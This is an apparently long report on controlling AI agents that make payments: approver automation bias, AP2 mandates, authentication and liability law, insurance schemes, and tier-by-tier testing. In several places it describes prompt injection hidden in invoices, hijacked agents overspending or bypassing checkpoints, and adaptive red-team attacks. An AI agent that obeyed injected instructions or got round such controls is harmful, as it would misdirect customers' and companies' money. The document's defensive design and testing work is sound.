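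In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had students monitor gauges in a simulated flight task. Some students also had an automated aid that was usually right. The researchers told them that the aid could be wrong but that the gauges were always accurate. When the aid failed to report an event, students using it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students who had only the gauges. When the gauges contradicted the aid's recommendation, students followed the aid about 65% of the time.

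*Automation Bias and Errors*, a follow-up study from 2000, found that two-person crews were no less prone to these errors than people working alone.

Professionals also defer to automated suggestions, though they may take a task more seriously than students in a simulator do. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to assess 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The most experienced radiologists chose the right category 82% of the time when the suggestion was correct, but only 46% of the time when it was wrong. The least experienced fell from 80% to 20%.

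These experiments didn't involve payments, so the percentages won't carry over. Approvers may do better when they can compare facts exactly, such as two account numbers, but will probably do worse on questions of judgement, such as whether a steel supplier might really sell consulting. On those questions, an agent's confident note could persuade them more than anything else on the screen.

Bad payments are harder to spot when they are rare, whoever prepared them. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had volunteers look for tools in cluttered images resembling airport X-rays. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one and 30% when only 1% did. Bad payments are much rarer than that. If four of a bank's 40,000 daily proposals were bad and its 381 reviewers checked them all, each reviewer would see a bad one about every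 95 working days.

### Giving the approver a real chance to catch the error

The first remedy is to build the approver's screen from the company's own records instead of data from the agent. The screen should show in large figures the total that will leave the bank, because Citibank's warning didn't include it.

The screen should also tell the approver why the payment was escalated and what to check, for example, "This account number replaced the old one two days ago, and nobody has confirmed it by phone." An approver who sees only "Needs approval" may click without checking. The reason should come from the rule that stopped the payment, because a model's explanation can make approvers defer more to the model. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), Bansal and colleagues found that AI explanations made people more likely to accept a recommendation whether or not it was correct.

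Hiding the agent's recommendation at first may help. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested designs that made people think before relying on an AI's advice, for example by having them decide before seeing it. These designs reduced overreliance compared with showing the advice and an explanation, but people liked them less. An approver could type the amount owed from the purchase order before the proposed amount appears. That would be tedious for every 12,000-dollar invoice but seems reasonable for a first wire to a new payee.

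The person who prepares a payment should never be the one who approves it, but this rule is harder to apply when an agent is involved. If a manager tells the agent to pay a supplier and then approves the proposal, the log lists two participants even though one person made both decisions. The checkpoint should therefore treat whoever instructed the agent as the preparer and send the proposal to someone else for approval. The approver also shouldn't be able to edit the supplier record, or a single dishonest employee could redirect a payment and approve it.

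Where two approvers are needed, they should check different things. One could confirm the account number with the supplier while the other compares the amount with the delivery record. If both look at the same screen, as Citibank's approvers did, they can both miss the same error.

Finally, the bank needs to know whether its reviewers catch bad payments. The FSB's draft recommends investigating reviewers who consistently approve an agent's recommendations without changing them. This is worth doing, but a high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. If 99% of escalated payments are good, a perfect reviewer will approve 99% of them, almost as many as a reviewer who approves everything without reading.

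Seeded test cases can distinguish the two. The bank adds realistic fakes of bad proposals to the queue, such as an invoice with a false account number, and records how many the reviewers reject. Airports similarly project images of weapons onto X-rays of real bags.

With 16 seeded cases a day among 800 real ones, the bank would have 320 results after 20 working days. Reviewing the seeded cases would take about an hour a day. If the reviewers caught 288, the detection rate would be 90%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 87% to 93%. The seeded cases would also make bad proposals less rare in the queue. The payment service must be unable to execute a seeded case, even if a reviewer approves it. Seeded cases must also look like real proposals, or reviewers will learn to recognise them.

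The results should affect how managers judge reviewers. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found in *Accountability and automation bias* (2000) that people made fewer of these errors when held accountable for their accuracy or overall performance. A bank that rewards reviewers for the number of payments they clear encourages speed over accuracy.

### Whether people can keep pace

Many people doubt that human review can continue as agents become more common. According to CNA's *Global watchdog calls for tighter controls on agentic AI in finance*, more than half of the financial firms in a survey by the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance were already using or piloting agents. The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI* interprets the FSB's draft as accepting that reviewing every decision does not scale, because an agent may take hundreds of intermediate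 steps and make a mistake at any of them. Part of the draft's solution is to have AI systems monitor agents and alert people.

This argument is convincing for an agent's intermediate steps but less so for payments. An agent might open forty documents before it proposes to pay the bracket supplier, and nobody could watch it do so for every invoice. But the checkpoint gives a person one proposal with a payee and an amount, which they can check in a few minutes. Triggers then limit how many proposals need a person's review. With the trigger for new payees, each of the eight reviewers would see a bad payment about every two and a half days instead of every 95 days. Selective review would take less time than reviewing everything, and reviewers would probably be more alert.

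Even when people review only some payments, their workload grows with the number of proposals. If the bank's agents submit 400,000 proposals a day instead of 40,000 and the rules still escalate 2%, the bank needs 77 reviewers. To manage with eight, it would have to cut the escalated share to 0.2%. It could do this safely by improving its records, for instance by confirming new suppliers before their first invoice arrives. It could also raise the threshold, which would save the same amount of work but let larger bad payments through without review.

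An attacker can also exploit reviewers' limited time. A hundred slightly suspicious invoices sent in one afternoon would fill the queue, and a tired reviewer might approve the fraudulent one among them. The bank can cap the number of escalations it accepts from one supplier or agent and hold the rest until the next day. It should never release payments because the queue is full.

Some payments need a decision before a person could review them. A card issuer, for example, has only seconds to answer while the customer waits at the till, so it has to approve or decline by rule and rely on a low limit for protection.

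People can also approve rules instead of individual payments. The Asian Banker describes a large bank, also mentioned in the FSB's draft, where an agent proposes new fraud-detection rules and staff approve each one before it takes effect. The bank's systems monitor more than 80 million signals a day, far more than staff could read, but there are few enough new rules for staff to review. The system has helped write or update three quarters of the bank's card-fraud rules, and the bank credits it with helping to cut fraud losses by over 20% in the first half of its 2026 financial year, though other factors may have contributed. Because a mistaken rule affects every payment it covers, reviewing a rule should take much longer than four minutes.

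## Proving the customer's consent and allocating losses

A customer who tells an agent to buy her a colour printer for up to €200 approves a rule rather than a specific payment. The agent later chooses the shop, the product and the price. If it chooses badly, someone has to decide whether she agreed to that payment and who bears the loss.

Payment law usually starts from an instruction. When a customer enters €180, selects a shop and presses "pay", her bank can point to the exact payment she approved. Davidovic and Tourpe explain that agents work from objectives and constraints instead. Their example is a buyer who asks for the latest book on a topic, from any platform, at the best price, without naming a seller or an amount. EU law lets customers consent in advance to a series of payments, so a general permission can count as consent. It is less clear how specific the permission has to be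 and what record would prove it.

### How an AP2 mandate works

The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) is one attempt to create such a record. Google developed it and later donated it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that sets login standards. According to the *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*, nobody can currently prevent prompt injection reliably, so the protocol treats every agent as a possible attacker.

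AP2 uses two mandates. The checkout mandate covers what the customer is buying and goes to the merchant. The payment mandate covers the money and goes to the customer's wallet provider, the merchant's payment processor and, where there is one, the card network. A mandate is "open" while it contains only conditions and "closed" once it refers to a particular purchase. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* describes how an agent buys something while the customer is away:

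1. The agent drafts the open mandates. A trusted screen, which runs on ordinary code, shows them to the customer, and she approves them, for example with a fingerprint.
2. The software behind the screen signs the mandates. They include the agent's public key, so nobody else can use them.
3. The agent finds a printer, and the merchant signs a record of the product, price and terms.
4. The agent signs the closed mandates, which contain a fingerprint of the merchant's record.
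5. The wallet provider tests the payment mandate against the customer's limits and releases a payment token. The merchant tests the checkout mandate, and its processor confirms that the token belongs to this purchase.
6. The merchant and the processor return signed receipts.

All these checks must run in deterministic code. The Universal Commerce Protocol (2026), a shopping standard that works with AP2, also requires the checkout mandate to include the merchant's signature. If the merchant later changes €180 to €195, the fingerprints no longer match.

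In the second step, AP2 also lets the agent's provider sign after the customer approves the screen, instead of requiring a signature from her own key. The provider's signature proves only that the provider claims she agreed, which is weaker evidence if she is in dispute with the provider.

A mandate can limit the amount, the payees, the payment method, the dates, the total budget and how often the agent may pay. It can also list acceptable products by identifier. A verifier must reject any mandate with a limit it doesn't recognise. In AP2's worked example, the agent has an hour to buy a particular pair of trainers from one shop for up to $200, and it pays $199.

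AP2 defines the maximum for a single payment in cents, so $200 is written as 20000, but one of its examples gives this maximum as 100.50. The separate budget limit appears as 1000.00. Software that reads 20000 as dollars would allow a payment 100 times too large.

An agent might also use one mandate for several purchases. AP2 forbids this unless the earlier attempt has failed, but it allows rather than requires wallet providers and networks to reject overlapping purchases. If the wallet provider doesn't keep count, a hijacked agent could complete five purchases of €180 under a €200 limit and spend €900.

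AP2 is weakest on revocation. It recommends short expiry times and advises agent providers to let customers manage active mandates, but it doesn't describe how to revoke a signed mandate. Deleting the mandate from the agent's app doesn't cancel copies. If the customer changes her mind ten minutes into a one-hour mandate, a copy could remain valid for another fifty minutes. The wallet provider or bank therefore needs its own list of cancelled mandates and has to check it before every payment.

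### Authentication for an amount nobody knows yet

A mandate doesn't replace the authentication that banks must carry out. Freshfields' *Agentic AI in the payments chain* (2026) explains that UK and EU rules generally require strong customer authentication for electronic payments. The customer has to provide two independent elements from three categories: something she knows, such as a PIN; something she has, such as a phone; and something she is, such as a fingerprint.

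Online payments also require dynamic linking. The customer must see the amount and the payee, and the authentication code must be specific to both. A bank could calculate the code like this:

code = MAC(k, amount, payee, n)

Here k is a secret key, n is a number used only once, and MAC is a function whose output nobody can compute without the key. If malware changes the amount or the payee, the code no longer matches, as with the checkpoint's signed permit.

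An agent that acts later breaks this sequence. If the customer authenticates on Monday and the agent finds a printer on Thursday, the code can't be linked on Monday to a final amount, or perhaps even to a payee. Freshfields notes that none of the current rules explicitly cover authentication that a human doesn't initiate. It suggests giving the agent a token, limited in time and scope, that proves the customer authenticated earlier. But on a plain reading of the rules, a spending limit such as "up to €200" isn't a specific amount, so firms may need to ask their regulator whether such a token is enough.

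The simplest solution is to ask the customer to confirm the final purchase. AP2 supports this, and a merchant that isn't sure what she wants can require it. She then sees the €180 price and the shop's name, and the bank can link the code to both. The agent can still search for a printer, but it can't buy a discounted one while she is asleep.

Some existing exemptions from strong authentication suit agents that pay bills. Under EU rules, a bank may skip it for payees on a trusted list that the customer has already authenticated, or for repeated payments of the same amount to the same payee. Neither exemption covers a shopping agent that chooses a new seller each time. Skipping strong authentication also exposes the bank to losses, because the customer then generally bears none of the loss from an unauthorised payment unless she acted fraudulently.

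### Reform in the EU and the UK

The EU is replacing its payment rules, but most of the changes are about two years away. The Paypers' *PSD3 and PSR clear ECON, fraud rules due from late 2028* reports that the European Parliament's economic affairs committee has approved the package and that the plenary vote is provisionally set for 14 December 2026. If the package is published between mid-January and the end of March 2027, the main refund rules will start to apply between November 2028 and January 2029.

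The customer's bank will still have to refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the next business day, unless it has objective grounds to suspect fraud or gross negligence. A new right covers consumers tricked by a fraudster impersonating their bank. They must report the fraud promptly to the bank and the police, and Legal 500's *EU PSD3/PSR* (2026) adds that the bank has to prove any gross negligence. This right would not cover an agent's payment to a fake shop, because nobody impersonated the bank.

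The Paypers also describes a dashboard where customers can see and withdraw their open-banking permissions. The dashboard would help a customer stop an agent that reaches her account through open banking, but not one that pays with a card token. Neither The Paypers nor Legal 500 lists a rule specifically for AI agents among the main changes.

The UK is considering the question more directly. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) said in March 2026 that it would consider whether agentic payments need new or different regulation, according to Payment Expert (2026). HM Treasury's *Modernising Payment Services Regulation Consultation* (2026) followed on 14 July. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) reports that the Treasury asks in it whether existing concepts of authentication, consent and liability for unauthorised payments still work for AI agents. The consultation closed on 6 October, according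 to the law firm Linklaters.

According to A&O Shearman, another law firm, the government has decided to revoke the statutory requirements for strong customer authentication so that the FCA can write rules based more on outcomes. The FCA could then accept an authenticated spending limit, but it hasn't committed to that. Firms have to follow the current requirements until the FCA replaces them.

Without guidance on liability, Freshfields looks to the UK's scheme for people whom fraudsters trick into making payments. The sending bank reimburses most consumers, up to £85,000, and the receiving bank contributes half. Freshfields warns that a similar scheme for agents could be expensive for banks, given how fast agents can pay. The comparison works best when a fraudster has deceived the agent, and offers little guidance on cases such as an honest shop selling the agent the wrong printer.

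### Unauthorised transfers in the United States

US law treats consumers and companies differently. Regulation E, which implements the Electronic Fund Transfer Act, covers electronic transfers from consumers' accounts, including debit-card payments. A customer whose card is stolen can lose at most $50 if she tells the bank within two business days of learning of the theft, and generally at most $500 if she tells it later. If she does not report an unauthorised transfer within 60 days of the bank sending the statement that shows it, she can face unlimited liability for later transfers that a report would have prevented.

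These limits apply only if the transfer was unauthorised, meaning that someone without actual authority initiated it and the customer received no benefit. Under Regulation E, a transfer is not unauthorised if the customer gave her card or password to the person who made it, unless she had told the bank that this person no longer had permission. The official commentary applies this rule even if that person is a relative or colleague who exceeds the customer's permission. It is unclear whether the rule covers AI agents, because it refers to a "person" and software is not a person. If it does, a customer who gives an agent her card details and a $200 limit could be fully liable when it spends $900.

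Some US banks have new terms that treat an agent's actions as the customer's own. The Act doesn't allow consumers to waive their rights by contract, so these terms can't remove the protection for a transfer that is legally unauthorised. But they may support the bank's argument that the customer gave the agent authority.

Wires between businesses fall under Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, which the states have adopted. Suppose a hijacked agent at the bracket manufacturer uses the company's key to send 48,200 dollars to a thief. If the agent had authority under ordinary agency law, the company bears the loss. Even if it didn't, the company usually bears the loss if the bank acted in good faith and followed a commercially reasonable security procedure that the two had agreed on.

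The company can shift the loss to the bank by proving that the order didn't come from anyone it had entrusted with payments, or from anyone who got access through its own systems. This would be hard to prove if a thief took over the company's agent.

A written restriction gives the company better protection. If the company instructs the bank in writing to accept agent-initiated wires only to listed accounts, and the bank accepts the instruction but pays another account, the bank can't rely on its security procedure to shift the loss to the company. The company should therefore also give the bank the most important limits in its agent's mandate.

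### The wrong printer for €180

Suppose a customer in the EU asks an agent for a colour printer costing up to €200, and the agent buys a black-and-white one for €180. The printer works, and the shop described it accurately.

The result depends partly on how specific her mandate was. If it listed three colour printers by product number, the shop should have rejected the purchase because the one she got wasn't on the list. If it contained only the €200 limit and the shop's name, the purchase correctly passed every check. AP2's standard limits can identify products but can't express a feature such as "prints in colour", although developers can define new kinds of limits.

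The agent may have put the black-and-white model on the list itself, and the customer may have approved the list without noticing. The mandate would then be evidence against her, even though the agent made the original mistake.

Suppose that her mandate contained only the price limit and the shop. It would answer some questions but not others.

| Question | What the mandate shows |
|---|---|
| Did she approve a €200 limit? | Yes, if the signature is valid and the screen was reliable |
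| Was the purchase within that limit? | Yes, because €180 is less than €200 |
| Did the shop charge the agreed price? | Yes, if the signed checkout and the receipts match |
| Did she ask for a colour printer? | Nothing, because that request is only in her conversation with the agent |
| Did she understand what she was approving? | Very little, since a fingerprint doesn't show that she read the screen |
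| Who should bear the loss? | Nothing, because that depends on the law and on contracts |

The customer could tell her bank that she never authorised this purchase. The bank would reply that she consented to payments of up to €200 at this shop, and it would probably have the stronger argument. Her case for a refund would be much stronger if the agent had paid €230 or used a different shop.

Consumer law gives her an easier remedy. EU customers can generally return goods they bought online within 14 days of delivery, without giving a reason. The shop would refund the €180 and the standard delivery charge, though she might have to pay for return postage. This right excludes tickets for an event on a set date, so it wouldn't cover one of AP2's own examples, in which an agent buys two concert tickets for up to $1,000.

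If she can't return the purchase, she could claim against the agent's provider, though its terms may exclude such claims. The mandate would help to show that the shop and the bank did their jobs, but she would need the record of her conversation to prove that the agent didn't do what she asked.

### The records needed to reconstruct a payment

Under current EU law, a bank that relies on a customer's consent has to prove that it authenticated and recorded the payment correctly. A record that someone used her card or login isn't necessarily enough to prove that she authorised it. A log of verdicts, such as the one in Singapore's SAFR framework, has to be part of a wider set of records:

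- **Consent.** The signed mandate, the exact screen the customer saw, how she authenticated, and whose key signed.
- **Changes.** Any later limit, complaint or cancellation, with the time it arrived.
- **The agent.** The versions of the model, prompt and tools it was using, and the customer's original request.
- **What the agent read and did.** Each document or web page as it was at the time, and each tool call with its result.
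- **The decision.** The proposal, the facts that the checkpoint looked up, the version of the rules, the verdict, any fraud score and any human approval.
- **The payment.** The details actually sent, the merchant's signed checkout, the receipts and the payment system's reference.

No single company will normally hold all of this. In the printer dispute, the bank might have the payment mandate, which gives the amount, the payee and a fingerprint of the checkout, but not the name of the printer. To identify the printer, it would need the checkout mandate from the merchant or the agent. The bank can use the fingerprint to confirm that they haven't altered the document, but can't use it to recover the document if both have deleted it. AP2 leaves retention and retrieval to others, so the parties should agree beforehand who keeps each record and for how long.

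They also have to keep the original encoded files, because the fingerprints match only those files. A database that stores only the amount and the product name couldn't reproduce the original evidence.

The agent's explanation can help investigators work out what went wrong, but it can't prove authorisation. Suppose the agent writes, "The customer said that black-and-white was fine." The model generated that sentence, and it may be a mistake or the result of a prompt injection. If the customer did say it, the evidence is the conversation log. Even an accurate account of why the agent chose the printer wouldn't show that the customer had allowed that choice. AP2 rejects model output as a basis for consent for much the same reason.

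These records contain a lot of personal information, including things the customer said that have nothing to do with the payment. Restricting access to them, and deleting them once the dispute period ends, would reduce the risk to her privacy.

### Financial guarantees for failures that remain

Good records help decide who was at fault, but they don't ensure that anyone pays. In *Quantifying Trust*, Hua, Peng and colleagues (2026) propose the Agentic Risk Standard, which arranges compensation before the agent starts work. They argue that technical safeguards can make failures less likely but can't eliminate them, because agents' behaviour is partly random. Other industries deal with similar risks through deposits, bonds and insurance.

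The standard distinguishes between two kinds of job. In one, the customer risks only the agent's fee, as when she orders a report. A third party holds the fee in escrow until an evaluator decides whether the work meets the agreement, then releases it to the agent or refunds it to the customer.

Holding the fee in escrow doesn't protect the customer enough if the agent needs the customer's money before anyone can judge the result. In that case, an underwriter can assess the job, charge a premium and promise to cover specified losses up to a limit. The underwriter may also require the agent's provider to put up collateral, which the provider can lose if the job fails.

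Hua and colleagues illustrate this with a user called Andy, who wants to exchange 10 US dollars for Canadian dollars. He offers a fee of $0.50, and the agent's provider asks for $2. The underwriter charges him a $0.20 premium and requires $1 of collateral from the provider. If the exchange fails in a way that the policy covers, the underwriter pays

payout = min(loss, policy limit)

If the policy covers all $10 and the underwriter keeps the collateral, a total loss costs the underwriter $9. The $0.20 premium covers the underwriter's expected losses only if total losses happen in fewer than about 2.2% of jobs (0.20 divided by 9). The fee and premium add up to 22% of the amount exchanged. These figures illustrate the method and aren't market prices.

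If Andy declines the premium or the provider refuses to post collateral, the job can continue only if Andy explicitly accepts the whole risk. This is useful because he learns before the money moves that nobody will compensate him for a loss.

The evidence for the standard is a simulation of users, providers and underwriters, which Hua and colleagues use to study the trade-offs between protecting users and getting providers to take part. They supply the risks and contract terms as inputs, so the simulation can't show how often real agents fail or what insurance would cost. Some of the researchers work for t54.ai, which publishes the software for the standard and so has an interest in its adoption.

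Pricing is probably the hardest practical problem. Suppose an underwriter covers 10,000 jobs like Andy's and collects $2,000 in premiums. If 1% of the jobs fail independently, it pays $900 net of collateral. If one faulty model update makes half the jobs fail on the same day, it pays $45,000. The underwriter would need large reserves or a cap on how many jobs it covers for any one model.

Someone also has to judge whether the agent failed. In the printer dispute, the customer would get compensation only if the agreement specified a colour printer and the policy covered that kind of mistake.

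The standard also doesn't solve the problem of consent. When Andy uses an assistant, the assistant and the underwriter can together release his money without him approving that release. A promise to repay him may satisfy Andy, but his bank still needs proof that he authorised the payment.

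## Testing whether each tier contains the failures assigned to it

An underwriter that insures an agent's payments and the bank that relies on the controls both need to know how often each control fails. A single score for the whole system doesn't measure this. If a tester hides an instruction in the bracket invoice and no money goes missing, the model may have ignored the text, the payee rule may have denied the payment, or the approver may have noticed. The tester learns that at least one tier worked, but not whether the others would have.

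Each tier therefore needs its own test, in which the tester assumes that the earlier tiers have failed. To test the fixed rules, for example, the tester writes a fraudulent proposal by hand and submits it with the agent's key, instead of waiting for a model to produce one.

| Failure | Tier that should stop it | Test | Sign of failure in operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented payment details | Fixed rules that compare the proposal with the supplier record and purchase order | Submit made-up suppliers and amounts to the checkpoint | A payment has no matching purchase order |
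| Injected instructions | The advisory role, which leaves the model without payment credentials, and the approved-payee rule | Hide instructions in invoices and let testers revise them after each failure | The agent calls tools that its task doesn't need |
| Split payments | Fixed rules on the total per invoice and per day | Propose €10,400 as two payments of €5,200 | Several payments just under the limit go to one supplier |
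| Duplicate execution | Fixed rules, with a unique reference for each payment | Cut the connection just after a payment and let the software retry | The bank statement shows two debits for one invoice |
| Wrong but permitted payments | Model-based checks, and the approver if a check escalates | Submit invoices for services that the supplier is unlikely to sell | Suppliers send refunds or chase unpaid invoices |
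| Careless approval | The human approver, backed by hard limits that no approver can lift | Add fake bad proposals to the queue | Approvals take a few seconds each |
| Bypassed checkpoint | Fixed rules, provided that only the checkpoint's payment service can pay | Try to pay with the agent's credentials through every interface | The bank statement shows a payment without a permit |
| Unavailable control | The checkpoint, by failing closed | Switch off each component in turn | Payments continue during an outage |

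Several of these signs appear only if someone compares the bank statement with the company's own records, so software should make that comparison at least daily. A payment without a permit is the most urgent finding, because it means money left by a route the checkpoint doesn't control. Wrong but permitted payments take the longest to show up, because all the internal records agree and the company may hear about the mistake only when the right supplier asks for its money.

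The second row is an example of red-teaming, in which people play the attacker. The Association of Banks in Singapore's *Handbook on Generative AI Guardrails in Banking* (2025) lists it as a guardrail for generative models. The handbook draws on more than thirty uses at member banks and includes invented output, overconfidence and inadequate human oversight among the main risks.

### The order of the tests

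The company should test boundary cases first because these tests need no model and put no money at risk. If the limit is €10,000 per payment, the checkpoint should allow €10,000.00 and escalate €10,000.01. It should deny zero, minus €9,900 and any amount without a currency. An account number added 47 hours and 59 minutes ago should still be in its 48-hour waiting period. Someone other than the programmer should work out the expected verdicts from the finance manual, because a programmer who misread the manual would build the same mistake into the tests. The tests run in seconds, so the company can repeat them after every change.

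Next, the company replays past payments through the checkpoint, perhaps all 60,000 from last year, and counts the good payments that the rules would have stopped and the known bad ones that they would have missed. The checkpoint has to use the records as they stood on the day of each payment. If staff blocked a fraudulent supplier in June and the replay uses today's list, the checkpoint will deny that supplier's invoice from May, and the rules will look better than they were. Replay is weak evidence about prompt injection, since criminals had little reason to hide instructions for a model in invoices that only clerks would read.

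Replayed data must never reach the live payment service. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), describes how test data cost Knight, a large US brokerage, nearly $7.5 million. Knight used the data in a weekend exercise in October 2011, and one of its desks was still using it when trading began on Monday.

In the third stage, the agent works on live invoices without execution rights. It submits proposals and the checkpoint returns verdicts, but clerks still pay the invoices themselves. Staff examine every disagreement between the agent and the clerk, because the mistake may be the clerk's. The daily total should include every payment the checkpoint would have permitted, or this stage won't test the daily limit. The payment service shouldn't have a working credential for the agent's payments yet, because someone could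 set a "test mode" switch wrongly. Approval rates from this stage are poor evidence, since approvers know that no payment they approve will be sent.

Engineers then deliberately cause faults in a copy of the system. They switch off the payee list, fill the disk that holds the audit log, and stop the checkpoint after it reserves an amount but before it issues the permit. They also submit several proposals at once to check that the daily limit holds. The system passes if no unauthorised payment goes out during a fault and no invoice is paid twice after recovery.

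A control that keeps running but gives wrong answers is harder to test for than an outage. *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework For Generative And Agentic Systems* (2026), by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, advises banks to plan for both. It covers new material for bank examiners from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises US national banks. If a fraud model starts scoring every payment at 0.0, the checkpoint won't fail closed, because it still receives a valid score each time. One remedy is to take a seeded case, like those for approvers, that the model has always scored above 0.9, submit it every few minutes, and stop all payments if the score drops.

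A limited release puts real money at risk for the first time. The earlier cap of 2,000 dollars a day would be a reasonable starting point. The company should decide beforehand what results would justify higher limits, for example 60 days in which every debit matched a permit and approvers rejected at least 90% of the fake proposals. Without such conditions, managers may raise the limits just because nothing has gone wrong yet. Low limits make the agent an unattractive target, so 60 days without incident is little evidence that it would withstand an attacker once it can pay 48,200 dollars.

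US supervisors are still working out how to judge trials like this. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures bank deposits, has asked for comments on how its examiners can tell unsafe adoption of technology from controlled experiments, according to FedScoop's *FDIC mulling changes to IT examination program as AI threats grow*.

The company should also practise a shutdown before it raises any limit. A manager gives the order without warning, and staff stop new proposals, cancel unused permits, revoke the agent's keys and find out which payments are still in progress. Someone times the interval from the order to the last payment. The maximum loss depends on that time plus the time it takes to notice the problem, which is usually longer and harder to rehearse. Reuters' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026) reports that US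 regulators have been asking banks how they would shut down autonomous systems.

A shutdown control can itself cause harm. Davidovic and Tourpe warn that a badly designed "kill switch" could become a single point of failure, or let an attacker halt payments by triggering it. They recommend graduated responses, with control spread across several points. A bank could first freeze payments to new payees, then lower the limits, and finally stop the agent. The rehearsal should include the restart, to check that proposals queued during the shutdown don't all go out at once.

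### Different evidence for rules and models

Because fixed rules are deterministic, a few well-chosen cases are better evidence than thousands of random payments. If a payment at the limit of €10,000.00 passes, one of €10,000.01 fails, and an engineer can read the comparison in the code, testing €7,312 adds nothing. Eight rules that each pass or fail have 2⁸ = 256 combinations, and a computer can try them all. These tests can still fail to reveal that a rule is missing because nobody thought to write it. The results apply only to the software and settings tested.

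A model has no written boundary to test, so testing it gives only an error rate for one configuration on one kind of input. Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026), from another law firm, notes that the OCC recognises this problem in its examiner material. A single validation may not be enough for a system whose outputs vary, or whose behaviour changes when someone updates the model, the prompt or a supplier's software. It may not be enough for human approvers either, since they may do worse on a Friday afternoon than they did in the test.

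Testing a fraud score requires both boundary cases, to check that the checkpoint holds a payment that scores above 0.9, and an error rate, to measure how often bad payments score that high.

Even a perfect test result leaves a good deal of room for error. Suppose a model reads 3,000 invoices without a mistake. If its true error rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of that result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰. The upper limit on p, at 95% confidence, is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

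(1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/3000) ≈ 0.1%

At that rate, a million payments would contain about 1,000 errors. If each error involved a $48,200 invoice and no other tier caught any, the errors would affect $48.2 million. The true rate may be far lower, but the test can't rule out 0.1%. A single error in the 3,000 trials would raise the limit to about 0.16%.

Lengthening the test lowers the limit only slowly. Lowering it to ten errors in a million would take about 300,000 trials without a mistake. At 1,000 invoices a week, that is nearly six years, and the model would have changed many times by then. For large payments, a hard cap on losses is therefore more useful than a longer test.

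The calculation also assumes that each trial provides new information. Suppose the 3,000 invoices come from 30 suppliers, each with its own layout, and the model reads each layout either always correctly or always incorrectly. The company has then effectively run only 30 trials, and up to about 9.5% of layouts could still cause errors.

The assumption of independence fails when attackers choose the inputs. Suppose a phrase that appears in one invoice in a million makes the model return a false amount. A random test of 3,000 invoices has a 0.3% chance of including it, but a criminal who discovers the phrase can put it in every invoice, and the error rate for those invoices is 100%. KAIROS, one of the earlier defences against prompt injection, was also weaker against attackers who kept adapting their text. Red-team results can't give a failure rate for attackers in general, so testers should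 report how many attempts they made, how much they knew about the system and whether they could revise their attacks.

### How ordinary software failed at Knight Capital

Software can run exactly as coded and still cause huge losses if the company installs it wrongly or sets no effective limit on what it can do, as happened at Knight Capital on August 1, 2012. Knight's order router, which split customers' share orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges, contained no generative model. In about 45 minutes it turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades, and Knight ultimately lost over $460 million.

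According to the SEC, Knight stopped using a function called Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. Power Peg used a counter to stop sending orders once it had bought or sold everything the customer wanted. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and didn't retest Power Peg. In July 2012 Knight began installing new code that reused the setting that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician missed one of the router's eight servers when copying the new code. Nobody else checked the work, and Knight had no rule requiring a second person to do so.

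Customers' orders with that setting started Power Peg on the eighth server, and it kept trading because its counter no longer worked. The other seven servers handled their orders correctly. A single test order sent to a random server would have had a seven-in-eight chance of passing. A company that runs a checkpoint on several servers should therefore repeat the boundary cases on each one after every change. The payment service should also refuse permits from any server that isn't running the current software and rules.

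Knight had limits, but they weren't connected to the router. The account that collected the unexplained trades had a limit of 2 million dollars, yet Knight ended up with positions of about 6.65 billion dollars. Its main monitoring tool showed positions only after the trades, didn't display the limits and fell behind when trading was heavy. Knight also didn't compare the orders leaving the router with the orders entering it, which would probably have exposed the fault almost at once. The equivalent check in a payment system is to compare debits with permits.

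Before the market opened, Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails containing the error "Power Peg disabled", but Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts and people generally didn't read them. Once trading began, staff had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect the router. They tried to repair it while it was running, and removed the new code from the seven working servers, which made those servers start Power Peg too.

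Knight had also reviewed its controls the year before, but the review mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked. It did not cover what would happen if the router malfunctioned. A company that starts from a list of its controls can easily make the same mistake, because a missing control isn't on the list. Starting from a list of failures makes a missing control easier to notice.

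The SEC (2013) announced that Knight would pay $12 million to settle the case, the agency's first under a rule on brokers' access to markets. Knight's loss was about 7% of the value of the positions, because it still owned shares that it could sell. A company whose agent sent the full value of those positions by instant transfer might recover very little of it.

### Many agents reacting alike

A company could pass all the tests described so far and still contribute to a failure across the whole payment system, because those tests include only its own agents. Other institutions' agents may respond to the same event in the same way.

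Davidovic and Tourpe's risk matrix has three entries on the combined effects of speed and similar behaviour. For each risk, the matrix gives the source and who would bear the cost.

| Risk | Source | Who bears the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Agents choose the same payment times or routes | Similar models with the same objectives | Payment systems, payment companies and people whose payments fail |
| Banks run short of cash during the day and payments queue up | Agents that optimise timing, and payment companies that don't constrain them | Payment systems, their participants and central banks that lend to them |
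| Agents pay faster than others can handle | Agents and platforms built for speed, and payment companies that don't slow them down | Payment companies and systems, and users whose errors spread |

Suppose ten banks use agents to decide when to send payments, and each agent waits for incoming money so that its bank needs less of its own. In a replay of last month's data, waiting seems to have little downside, because other banks' payments arrive at 11 a.m. as they did then. If all ten banks adopt the agent, nothing arrives at 11, because every bank is waiting for the others. Each agent has stayed within its limits, and no single bank's log contains an error. This behaviour is plausible because OpenAI's o3 model held back small payments in the earlier liquidity experiment, although that experiment had only one cash manager.

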